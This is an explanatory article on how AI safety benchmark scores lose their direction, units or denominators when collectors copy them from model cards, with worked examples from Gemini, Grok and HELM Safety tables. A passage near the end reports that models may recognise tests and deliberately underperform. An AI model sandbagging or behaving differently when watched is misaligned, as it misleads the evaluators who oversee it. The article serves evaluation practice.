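# How collecting AI safety scores second-hand can reverse their meaning

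## How a safety score travels from a model card to a dashboard

A safety evaluation tests how often an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves harmfully, or whether it has a dangerous ability, such as guiding someone through making a weapon. In most tests of harmful behaviour, a tester sends the model a set of prompts and a grader (a person or another model) judges each response. A counting rule, called a metric, then turns the judgements into one number, such as the share of responses judged unsafe. A set of prompts together with its metric is a benchmark. Developers publish the numbers in the document that accompanies a new model, called a model card or, by some developers, a system card.

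*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) is a small benchmark of this sort. Its 100 prompts cover five areas of harm, and nearly any model should refuse them all. Trained annotators labelled 3,000 responses from 15 models, and the published score was the percentage of unsafe responses, so lower is safer. Some models gave no unsafe responses, but most responded unsafely to more than 20% of the prompts, and the worst to more than half.

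Many people who use these scores never open the document they came from. They find them in a collector, meaning a dashboard, leaderboard, database or program that republishes other people's scores. One open collection, Every Eval Ever, holds around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models, and its contributors had to convert them from 31 reporting formats, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents about 102,000 results through a public website. Both collections mix safety scores with scores for coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

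Researchers, buyers, regulators and journalists rely on these tables, often because they have no better information about the model. Dave, Truong and colleagues write in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) that buyers use scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot check themselves. Regulators see leaderboards, technical reports and audits, but not the abilities behind them, and investors direct money partly by the same scores. Branford and Kraft point out in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that journalists spread leaderboards further by quoting them. People seem to keep using leaderboards even when they distrust them. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of eight computer science researchers, seven knew that developers can game a fixed test, but they still used leaderboards. One interviewee could not say what a score of 68% or 72% on a well-known knowledge test means, and a purchasing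 officer is unlikely to know either.

### What a number needs beside it

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses the value 0.31 as an example. This counts as a good result for a toxicity rate (the share of a model's outputs that a grader marks as toxic), because lower is better, but a poor one for a coding pass rate (the share of programming tasks that a model solves at the first attempt). Calling the toxicity rate good is still generous, because about three in ten of the model's outputs are toxic. A score's direction (whether a higher value means safer or less safe) only shows which way improvement lies. To judge whether 0.31 is good enough, a reader also needs other models' scores or a set limit.

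A safety score needs five more facts beside it. In a made-up example, a developer prints this line in a model card: "Model A, unsafe responses on SimpleSafetyTests: 3%."

| Fact | For the invented line | What a reader might conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Lower is safer | Model A is safe 3% of the time |
| Range | 0 to 100 | Model A scored 3 out of 5, about average |
| Unit | Per cent of responses | Three responses were unsafe, out of some unknown number |
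| Denominator | 100 prompts that a model should refuse | 3% of ordinary conversations turn harmful |
| Variant | March release, no safety instructions, human grader | The figure holds for everything sold as Model A |
| Who measured it | The developer | An outside laboratory confirmed it |

A variant is a specific combination of model version, settings, safeguards, number of attempts and grader. The variant matters because scores from nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

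The choice of prompts in the denominator can even determine whether a high refusal rate is good or bad. *XSTest* (2023) contains 200 unsafe prompts along with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-4 refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts outright, which is what a developer wants, but an assistant that refused 97.5% of the harmless ones would be nearly useless.

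### From the model card to the screen

The invented 3% can pass through six stages on its way to a reader: publication, extraction, name matching, rescaling, combination and display. Collectors skip some of these stages and merge others.

The developer chooses what to publish in a model card. On Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, the scores in a card often come from the model's own author, as Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* notes. People who later reuse those scores can't see what the author left out. An author can easily omit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In the *SimpleSafetyTests* experiments, a system prompt that stressed safety substantially reduced unsafe responses, so a rate of 3% unsafe responses with such a prompt isn't equivalent to 3% without it.

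Extraction means copying a number and its description from the source into a table or database. Reuel and colleagues write that the usual row is a flat triple of model, benchmark and score. Model A's line becomes "Model A, SimpleSafetyTests, 3", which omits the word "unsafe" that showed the score's direction. Hugging Face's format for storing scores requires only a dataset, a task and a value. The EvalEval Coalition offers a program that fills in these fields from fuller records and adds a date, but leaves direction, range and unit to be looked up through a link to the source. So far this does no harm, because the program handles four benchmarks that all measure accuracy, where higher is better. A toxicity rate in the same format would appear without its direction, range or unit.

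Next the collector has to decide which names refer to the same thing. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The program that Reuel and colleagues built looks for an exact match in a list of known aliases. If it finds none, it tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then without certain suffixes. It keeps a release date like "2024-11-20" in a separate field. Discarding the date could merge two models into one. In *HELM Safety*, for example, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models, and they had to warn readers that their top score belonged to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had since released a newer model under the same name.

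Rescaling puts different metrics on one scale and may deliberately reverse their direction. The SimpleSafetyTests paper counts unsafe responses. Kaiyom and colleagues report results on the same benchmark as a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for less risk, so Model A's 3% would become roughly 0.97. The match would not be exact because they ran the benchmark themselves and averaged the ratings of two AI judges. Those ratings include values between safe and unsafe, according to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page that republishes their results, so nobody can convert the score back into a count of unsafe responses. In their list of benchmarks, Kaiyom and colleagues also call the metric a "harmfulness score", although a high value means little harm. A collector who copied that label with the number would describe one of the safest models as almost entirely harmful.

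Some rescaling also hides how high or low the original scores were. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, puts a minus sign in front of every metric where lower is better, then rescales the results so that the best model gets 1.0 and the worst 0.0. Applied to safety, this method would give models with unsafe rates of 1%, 2% and 3% the same scores (1.0, 0.5 and 0.0) as models with unsafe rates of 30%, 60% and 90%.

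A program can also guess whether higher values of a metric are better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares each metric with the models' ranks on a leaderboard and flips the metric if higher values go with worse ranks. This works if the leaderboard is right, but if somebody sorted it backwards, the program will flip the metrics that were correct.

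Kaiyom and colleagues combine the scores from their five benchmarks into one number by taking the plain average. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, copied their leaderboard's scores for six models into a table in November 2025. In that table, xAI's Grok-4 has an average of 0.84. It scores between 0.92 and 0.97 on four of the benchmarks, but 0.40 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A dashboard that showed only the average would hide the low HarmBench score.

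When a score is displayed, the collector chooses the words that appear next to it. The institute's table gives the leaderboard release and the date the scores were copied, which is more than many collectors provide. Its only explanation of the scores is the note "max score = 1". Readers have to guess that 1 is the safe end, and the opposite convention is also in use. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks as the safest frontier model because it scored lowest on a dashboard's risk index. Stanford AIMS avoids the problem by stating that 1 is the best score and 0 the worst.

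Scores displayed in one place are often extracted for use in another. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* invites programmers to build dashboards from its leaderboards, and the fields it supplies include rank, model, value, author and source, but not direction, unit or range. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, has a section on HELM Safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) then reported that Anthropic had come first with a C+. Readers know that an A is better than a C, but they could not have found out from the article if one of the numbers behind a grade had been read in the wrong direction.

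### Three kinds of inversion

An inversion occurs when a score's meaning is reversed somewhere along this route. It can affect a single result, a comparison between two models or an overall change. The invented examples below use the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw harmful behaviour from a model that succeed, as judged by a grader. A lower rate means a safer model.

- A single result: the model card gives an attack success rate of 4%, and the dashboard shows "safety score: 4 out of 100". A model that resisted 96 attacks in 100 looks defenceless.
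- A pair of models: the rate is 4% for model A and 30% for model B, and a leaderboard that sorts from high to low puts B first.
- An overall change: between two releases, a model's refusals of harmful requests rise from 90% to 92% and its attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%. A collector averages the two figures as they stand and gets 55 for the old release and 51 for the new one, a loss of 4 points.

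In the last example both measures improved. Before averaging, the collector should have converted the attack success rate into an oriented score, one where higher always means safer. The rates of 20% and 10% then become 80 and 90, the averages are 85 and 91, and the change is a gain of 6 points. Proofreading the faulty table against the model card would not have caught the error, because every figure was copied correctly. Proofreading would also miss the error in the pair, where only the sort order is wrong.

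### Inversions, noise and bad tests

Scores can also change when a test is rerun, because models pick their words partly at random. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on published tests and compared the scores answer by answer. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is about what one would expect from this randomness. If a model has a 3% chance of responding unsafely to each of 100 independent prompts, the standard error of its score is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points. A second run that gave 1% or 5% would not be surprising. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.17 points.

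A larger test does not reduce the error caused by inverting a score. If a reader mistakes an unsafe rate *p* for a safe rate, the implied unsafe rate is 1 − *p*, which is off by |1 − 2*p*|. The error is largest when the result is clearest, near 0% or 100%. It is zero at an unsafe rate of 50% and 94 percentage points at 3%.

A badly designed test is a different problem, because the fault exists before anyone copies the score. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or on no definition at all. Even an accurate copy of a score from such a test has the same fault. Going back to the model card will not fix it, though it can usually correct an inversion if the developer recorded whether higher or lower scores are safer.

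## Direction: when a higher number means safer, less safe, or neither

Checking the original model card helps only if the card shows the direction in a form that a reader or a program can recognise. For example, Google DeepMind has published nearly the same five-row safety table in at least nine cards for its Gemini models since November 2025, and over that time it has marked direction with colours, footnotes and plain words.

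### The Gemini 3.1 Pro table

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The safety table lists only the change from the older model to the newer one, not a score for either.

| Evaluation | What it measures, in Google's description | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | Content safety under Google's policies | +0.10% (non-egregious) |
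| Multilingual safety | The same policies across several languages | +0.11% (non-egregious) |
| Image to text safety | Content safety under Google's policies | -0.33% |
| Tone | Objective tone of the model's refusals | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | Ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe | -0.08% |

The +0.10% on text safety is a small loss, because the row counts responses that break Google's content policies and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced slightly more of them than Gemini 3 Pro did. A reader would naturally take it as a gain, since Google introduces these figures as increases or decreases "in performance". Google states the direction in words only in a footnote on tone, where a positive number is an improvement. For the other four rows it relies on colour, green for improvements and red for regressions, which is lost when a program extracts plain text from the PDF.

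Suppose a collector averages the five rows to show whether the new model is safer. Google does not do this, but averaging is a common way to get a headline number. Taken as printed, the rows give:

(0.10 + 0.11 - 0.33 + 0.02 - 0.08) / 5 = -0.036

Anyone who assumes that higher is better will conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly worse than its predecessor. To get an oriented mean, the collector has to flip the sign of every row where lower is better, which is all of them except tone:

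(-0.10 - 0.11 + 0.33 + 0.02 + 0.08) / 5 = +0.044

The name and description of the refusals row imply opposite directions. The -0.08 is an improvement if the row measures unjustified refusals, but a decline if it measures the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts". In the second case, -0.08 keeps its minus sign and the oriented mean shrinks to +0.012.

Google DeepMind's July card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), has a row with the same name and description that shows +5.32% and is labelled "Lower is better". The accompanying text describes this as a slight regression and explains that the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. The row therefore counts refusals, so the description is misleading and +0.044 is the right figure.

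The 3.1 Pro card contains one clue to direction that remains after plain-text extraction. Google's reviewers check apparent losses by hand, and the tag "non-egregious" appears next to the two safety rows that got worse. But a collector would have to know what the tag means, and Google does not attach it to every loss.

This arithmetic involves tiny changes and only illustrates how to handle signs. Google warns that its automated results vary, and the card does not give the number of test prompts. If each model had answered 10,000 prompts and broken policy on about 3% of them, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be √2 × 0.17, or about 0.24 percentage points. The text and multilingual changes are less than half that size, and even the image change could plausibly be due to chance.

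Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), published a month later, has much larger changes. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the new model improved on all five rows:

- text safety: -1.18%
- multilingual safety: -1.84%
- image safety: -21.7%
- tone: +14.59%
- unjustified refusals: -14.41%

The mean of the figures as printed is -4.91, but it is +10.74 when they are oriented so that a positive number always means improvement. A collector who ignored direction would report a clear decline for a model that improved on every measure in the table.

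### From colours to words

Google used to state the direction outright. The June 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that a decrease in a safety row means a lower violation rate and an increase means a higher one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, omits this explanation and has only the footnote on tone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), published a month later, omits the footnote too, leaving colour as the only guide to the direction of each row.

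The tone footnote returned in 2026, but nobody seems to have revised it. In the 3.1 Pro card, it describes improvements "compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro", while the column above it compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro. It also covers "instruction following", a row that the 2.5 Flash table had and this one lacks. The 3.1 Flash-Lite card has the label "Lower is better" beside the cost per million tokens, where few readers would need it, but its safety table has no such label.

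Colour was not reliable even for people looking at the original page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) describes the improvements in a table as blue and the regressions as orange, but the table's footnote describes them as green and yellow.

The labels first appeared in July 2026, in the 3.5 Flash-Lite card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Every safety row now had "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" in the same cell as the number, where a program is likely to pick it up. The units were still inconsistent. The column heading was in percentage points, but most cells had a per cent sign, and the tone result for 3.6 Flash was -3.31 with no unit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, have both the direction and "pp", for percentage points, in the cells.

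The table below shows what a collector would get from each card by averaging the five rows as printed, and by orienting them first.

| Model | Card published | Direction of the safety rows | Mean as printed | Oriented mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Colour | +0.90 | +2.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | Colour | -2.38 | +3.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | Colour | -0.04 | +0.04 |
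| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Mar 2026 | Colour | -4.91 | +10.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Colour | +0.64 | +2.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Jul 2026 | Words | -0.14 | +1.36 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Jul 2026 | Words | -1.97 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 2026 | Words | +0.21 | -0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sep 2026 | Words | +1.26 | -1.18 |

The two means have opposite signs in seven of the nine tables. Let *T* be the change in tone and *L* the sum of the changes in the other four rows. The mean as printed is (*T* + *L*)/5 and the oriented mean is (*T* - *L*)/5, so their signs differ whenever *L* is larger in size than *T*. This will happen often, because *L* combines four rows and *T* is only one. The exceptions are Gemini 3 Pro, where tone rose by 7.9 and the other four rows added up to -3.4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the figures were 8.9 and -5.7. In both cases, the mean as printed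 has the wrong size, and its sign is right only because the change in tone happened to be larger than the sum of the others.

Ignoring direction makes an overall improvement look like a decline for five of the models. It also makes a small decline look like an improvement for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Labels solve the problem of direction but don't prevent other errors. In the 3.7 Flash table, the image safety cell contains "No change" instead of a zero, so a program that skips cells without a number will average four rows and get an oriented mean of -0.50 instead of -0.40. Google's wording around the tables can also be uneven. Google wrote that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on the multilingual violation rate, which fell by 5.45 points, but that performance had "regressed slightly" when the rate rose by 5.4 points in 3.8 Flash. A collector who copied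 only the words would record a solid gain and a minor setback, though the two changes were almost the same size.

Readers also cannot reliably add up the changes from card to card, because Google keeps revising its tests. Summing the text safety rows from 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash gives a fall of 4.48 points since Gemini 3 Flash, but each of these cards includes a warning that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The 3.8 Flash card also changes the description of the tone test, which now covers the model's "responses" instead of its refusals.

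Collectors have far more material to copy from for Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is listed as updated on 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, and most of it covers severe risks and the safeguards against them.

### How the Gemini 2.5 Flash results reached the public

Google's safety table made news in spring 2025, when the company reported that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 4.1 points higher on text and 9.6 points higher on images than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two summaries both got the direction right. Briefly's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety*, a digest of a TechCrunch article, describes "a regression of 4.1%" in text safety and 9.6% in image safety. The word "regression" shows that the change was for the worse, and it is likely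 to survive if somebody copies the sentence into another article.

The digest also describes both metrics as measures of how well the models adhere to safety guidelines. With that description, the original "+4.1%" would look like an improvement, reversing its meaning. The writer avoided this by replacing the plus sign with a word.

The other summary has the wrong unit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents, some of it machine-written. According to OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), the new model generates "4.1% more unsafe text" than the old one. That wording describes a relative change, but Google reported an absolute one. Suppose the older model broke policy in 5% of its responses (an invented figure, since the card gives no starting rates). A rise of 4.1 percentage points would take the rate to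 9.1%, or 82% more unsafe text, while a relative rise of 4.1% would take it only to 5.2%. The OECD's summary also describes the image result as "9.6% more unsafe image captions", although the image test covers all text responses to prompts that include a picture, not only captions.

Both summaries used the preview figures. The general release did worse, with changes from 2.0 Flash of +8.7% on text and +12.9% on images. The multilingual figure changed sign, from -0.49% for the preview to +1.55% for the general release. Anyone who recorded the press figures under "Gemini 2.5 Flash" would have the direction right but would be attributing the preview's results to the general release.

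The figures for the general release also show that an average can mislead even when every sign is correct. All three safety rows got worse, but tone improved by 12.7 and instruction following by 33.5, so the oriented mean of the five rows is +4.61. A dashboard that used this mean as its safety score would show an improvement.

### The same behaviour counted both ways

Two testers can score the same behaviour in opposite directions, one by counting refusals and the other by counting answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists a result with the category "Refusals", the metric "answer rate" and the value 0.00. The test consists of requests that the model ought to refuse, so 0.00 means that it answered almost none of them, which is about the best possible result. If a collector keeps the category and the value but drops the metric, readers will see "Refusals: 0.00" and conclude that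 the model never refuses anything. Even with the metric included, the row is easy to misread, because a high answer rate is usually good on a test of general knowledge.

If every response counts as either an answer or a refusal, the refusal rate is one minus xAI's answer rate, so an answer rate of 0.00 becomes a refusal rate of 1.00. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a second model that grades whether Grok assisted with the request or refused it, on a test carried over from the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

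Subtracting a score from 100 doesn't reliably reverse its direction when there are three possible verdicts. Suppose a grader sorts 100 responses to harmful requests into 90 refusals, 6 partial answers and 4 full answers. One developer reports a refusal rate of 90%. Another, whose model behaved identically, reports a full-answer rate of 4%. A collector who subtracts the second figure from 100 gets 96% and ranks the second model higher. Honesty tests can have the same problem, because a model under pressure may tell the truth, lie or dodge the question. Subtracting the percentage of lies from 100 and labeling the result "honesty" counts the dodges as honest answers.

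The original SimpleSafetyTests and the version in HELM Safety are also scored in opposite directions. Row names make it more likely that a reader or a program will mix up the direction, because some names suggest the wrong one. Google's "safety" rows count violations, while HELM's "harmfulness score" rises as harm falls.

### Scores with their best value in the middle

Target-valued metrics have their best value somewhere inside the range, so neither "higher is better" nor "lower is better" is true of them. The best-known examples measure social bias.

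CrowS-Pairs is a set of paired sentences. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other, and the two are otherwise nearly identical, usually differing only in the social group they mention. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyped sentence more probable:

score = 100 × (pairs where the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence) / (all pairs)

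The target score is 50. A score of 100 means the model always prefers the stereotype, and a score of 0 means it never does, which is also a systematic preference.

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, asks questions about people from different social groups. Some questions come with enough information to answer them. Others don't, and there the right answer is "unknown". For questions with enough information, the bias score is:

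*s* = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype) / (answers other than "unknown") - 1

The bias score runs from -1, where every answer other than "unknown" goes against the stereotype, to +1, where every one matches it. The target is 0. For questions without enough information, the benchmark computes the same score and multiplies it by one minus the model's accuracy, so a model that usually gives the correct answer, "unknown", scores near zero.

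Suppose a model gets 100 questions that lack the information needed to answer them. It correctly says "unknown" to 80 and guesses on the other 20, 15 times with the stereotype and 5 times against it. The bias among its guesses is 2 × 15/20 - 1 = 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.8, so the final score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Subtracting 5 from 15 and dividing by all 100 questions gives the same result, and is perhaps the easiest way to understand the score.

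To put such a score on a scale where higher is always better, a collector has to measure its distance from the target:

oriented score = 1 - |*x* - *t*| / *d*

Here *x* is the published score, *t* is the target, and *d* is the greatest possible distance from the target. For CrowS-Pairs, *t* and *d* are both 50. For BBQ, *t* is 0 and *d* is 1.

Two invented models score 30 and 55 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means even treatment. A collector who believes that lower is better will prefer the model with 30. But its oriented score is 1 - 20/50 = 0.60, while the model with 55 gets 1 - 5/50 = 0.90 because it is much closer to even treatment. The rule "lower is better" works when both scores are above 50, so a collector could use it for years before a model that overcorrects and scores below 50 is ranked wrongly.

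Averaging scores before orienting them can hide bias. If a model scores +0.4 on BBQ questions about age and -0.4 on questions about religion, the average is 0, which looks perfect. Orienting each score first, as 1 minus its distance from 0, gives 0.6 for each topic and 0.6 overall. The oriented score no longer shows whether a model leans towards stereotypes or against them, so the original number should stay in the table beside it.

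Even with a label in each cell, a table that contains only changes, like Google's, cannot show whether a model improved on these metrics, because that depends on the model's starting score. A BBQ change of +0.05 is an improvement for a model that started at -0.10 but a decline for one that started at zero.

A model can reach the target score without being fair. A program that chose at random would score about 50 on CrowS-Pairs and about 0 on BBQ. On BBQ, at least, its poor accuracy would reveal the problem.

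### Why a refusal rate needs a partner

A model can get a perfect refusal rate on a test made up only of harmful prompts by refusing everything, so the score's direction is less clear than it seems. xAI's answer rate of 0.00 could come from a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly or from one that refuses every request. To tell which, a reader needs the refusal rate on prompts that the model should answer.

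xAI trains with this in mind. According to its Grok 4.20 card, xAI uses both benign and harmful queries in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good responses, to improve the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. A score on harmful requests alone can't show where that boundary ended up.

One way to combine the two refusal rates is to subtract the rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0 (100 - 100), as does one that refuses nothing. An invented model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones scores 58, while another with rates of 93% and 3% scores 90. But subtraction treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be. For questions about nerve agents, a regulator could reasonably prefer the stricter model, which lets through 2% of harmful requests instead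 of 7%, while a company choosing a customer service assistant probably wouldn't. It is safer to print both rates and let readers weigh them.

Google's tables report both violations and unjustified refusals, but only as changes. If a developer simply makes a model more cautious, violations should fall and unjustified refusals should rise. This happened with Gemini 3 Pro, where text violations fell by 10.4 points and unjustified refusals rose by 3.7, and with 3.5 Flash-Lite, where text violations fell by 8.14 points and unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. By contrast, Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Flash more willing to engage with prompts that earlier models may have wrongly refused, and its text violations rose by 8.7 points.

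Both rates fell in two other models. Text violations fell by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals by 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, and by 1.18 and 14.41 points for 3.1 Flash-Lite. Extra caution alone would not lower both rates, so these models seem to have got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A collector who copied only the text safety row would find 3.5 Flash-Lite's fall of 8.14 points far more impressive than 3.1 Flash-Lite's 1.18, and could not tell that part of 3.5 Flash-Lite's gain came from refusing more legitimate questions. Both rates rose slightly for Gemini 3.7 Flash, by 1.17 and 0.84 points.

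### When a high score is both an achievement and a warning

A test of a dangerous ability measures what a model can do, and many dangerous abilities have legitimate uses. The 3.7 Flash card presents ability in biology as an achievement in one place and a concern in another. The table of results lists 82.1% on LABBench2, a test of real-world biology research tasks, up from 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. Further down, Google DeepMind assesses whether the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Expert testers found that it gave a modest advantage over what people can get from the web, and some of them got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried.

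Google compares these findings with a critical capability level rather than converting them into a score where lower is better. A model at that level could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. A lower alert threshold gives early warning. In this area, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. A single number on a dashboard could not easily convey that, whether higher meant safer or less safe.

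A high cybersecurity score can also be either welcome or worrying, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tests. That would look excellent on a leaderboard of technical skill, but in the 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind gives it as grounds for an alert. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish, and it did not reach the critical level. Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which announced Google's next flagship model, presented cyber defence as one of that model's three main selling points.

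The Argon report has three sections headed "Cybersecurity". One is in the assessment of misuse risk, and the others are in the chapters on how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. A high value for the model's hacking ability would be concerning, while high safeguard coverage would be reassuring. An extracted row containing only "Argon, cybersecurity, 90%" could mean either.

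Direction can even reverse twice within one measurement. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up a script that gives an existing model further training. It cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. A lower running time is better, but Google converted the times into a score where higher is better, and on that score the model did twice as well as the human baseline. The test was meant to show whether the model could dangerously accelerate AI research, so for safety a higher score is worse. The model's average score across all the tasks was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold.

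Words can mislead in the same way as numbers. In the cyber section of the 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind reports that the model's extended reasoning mode "performs considerably worse" than the standard one after accounting for the cost of running it. A program that searches safety documents for bad news might well flag that sentence, even though a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous.

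Subtracting each dangerous-ability score from 100 and calling the result safety would cause a different problem, because the least capable model would rank first. A model that can barely write code would rank above a highly capable one with excellent safeguards. It makes more sense to keep ability scores in their own column, beside the threshold and the safeguards, and to leave them out of any average with refusal or violation rates.

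A low score on a dangerous-ability test shows that a model lacks the ability only if the testers managed to bring it out, and Google acknowledges in the 3.7 Flash card that its tests of harmful manipulation may fail to do so. A model might also recognise a test and hold back. According to the same card, 3.7 Flash can tell when it is in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. The Argon report's assessment of weapons risks includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A collector has no good reason to record a low score as a safe one until testers have ruled out both possibilities.

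## Scale, units and denominators

A collector can get the direction of a score right and still be badly wrong about its size. A violation rate recorded as 0.8 could mean that a model breaks policy in 0.8% of responses or in 80%.

### Proportions, percentages and percentage points

A proportion runs from 0 to 1 and a percentage from 0 to 100, so an unsafe rate of 0.02 is the same as 2%. If the rate rises to 3%, the absolute change is one percentage point. The relative change divides that by the starting rate:

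relative change = (new rate - old rate) / old rate = (3 - 2) / 2 = 50%

The OECD's summary of the Gemini 2.5 Flash results mixed up the two, and the per cent signs in Google's safety tables make that an easy mistake.

Relative changes also depend on which outcome the tester counts. In the same example, safe responses fell from 98% to 97%, a relative fall of about 1%. A press release could truthfully report 50% more unsafe responses or 1% fewer safe ones.

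The choice of unit can change which developer ranks first. Suppose one developer cuts its violation rate from 20% to 15%, and another cuts its rate from 2% to 1%. The first improved more in percentage points (5 against 1), but the second improved more in relative terms (50% against 25%). Either ranking is legitimate, but a table that takes "5" from one model card and "50" from the other is not, because it mixes the two units, and nobody can correct it without the starting rates.

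Adding up changes over several releases only works with percentage points. If a rate goes from 2% to 3% and then to 1.5%, the relative changes are +50% and -50%, which sum to zero even though the rate has fallen by a quarter. In percentage points, the changes are +1 and -1.5, which correctly sum to -0.5.

### How guessing the unit punishes the safest models

A program that merges tables from many sources may have to guess whether a number is a proportion or a percentage. One tempting rule is to treat any value up to 1 as a proportion and multiply it by 100. Here is what the rule does to a column of violation rates that the developers printed as percentages:

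| Printed rate (%) | Rate after the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 3.0 | 3% |

The model that broke policy in 0.8% of its responses now looks like the worst of the five. If a developer cut its rate from 1.1% to 0.9%, the dashboard would show an increase from 1.1% to 90%.

On most tests of knowledge or coding, this rule would cause few errors, because a useful model rarely scores below 1%. It would cause more with safety rates, because good results cluster near zero. It would also inflate small changes. The fall of 0.33 that Google reported on image safety for Gemini 3.1 Pro would become a fall of 33.

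Mistaking a proportion for a percentage is more dangerous than the reverse. If a developer reports an attack success rate of 0.8 as a proportion and a collector enters it unconverted in a column of percentages, a model that fails against 80% of attacks appears to resist more than 99% of them.

A single value above 1 shows that the column can't be all proportions, so it helps to check the whole column before converting. But the check fails if every model in the table scores below 1%, or if the rows come from developers who use different units.

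Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can compare a model's numerical answer with the right one after removing currency symbols and thousands separators. It leaves the percent sign in place because "60% is ambiguous", according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. A score's record can also include its unit. In one example from Reuel and colleagues, a score of 0.843 on a science test is stored with the unit "proportion", a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, so a program can safely display it as 84.3%.

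Some scores are not rates. Batzner and colleagues' format stores ratings of low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and keeps the names in a separate field. A program that applied the rule above without reading the names would turn a "low" risk rating into 100%.

### What the rate is a share of

Even with the right unit, a percentage means little unless the reader knows its denominator. In the following invented example, two models each get 100 factual questions.

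| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Declined to answer | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 33% | 67% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 50% |

Model A looks better with the first two denominators and worse with the last. Dividing by all questions shows how often a user should expect a wrong answer. Dividing by attempts shows how often an answer is wrong when the model gives one. The last row measures how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer. A developer could reasonably call any of these a hallucination rate, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

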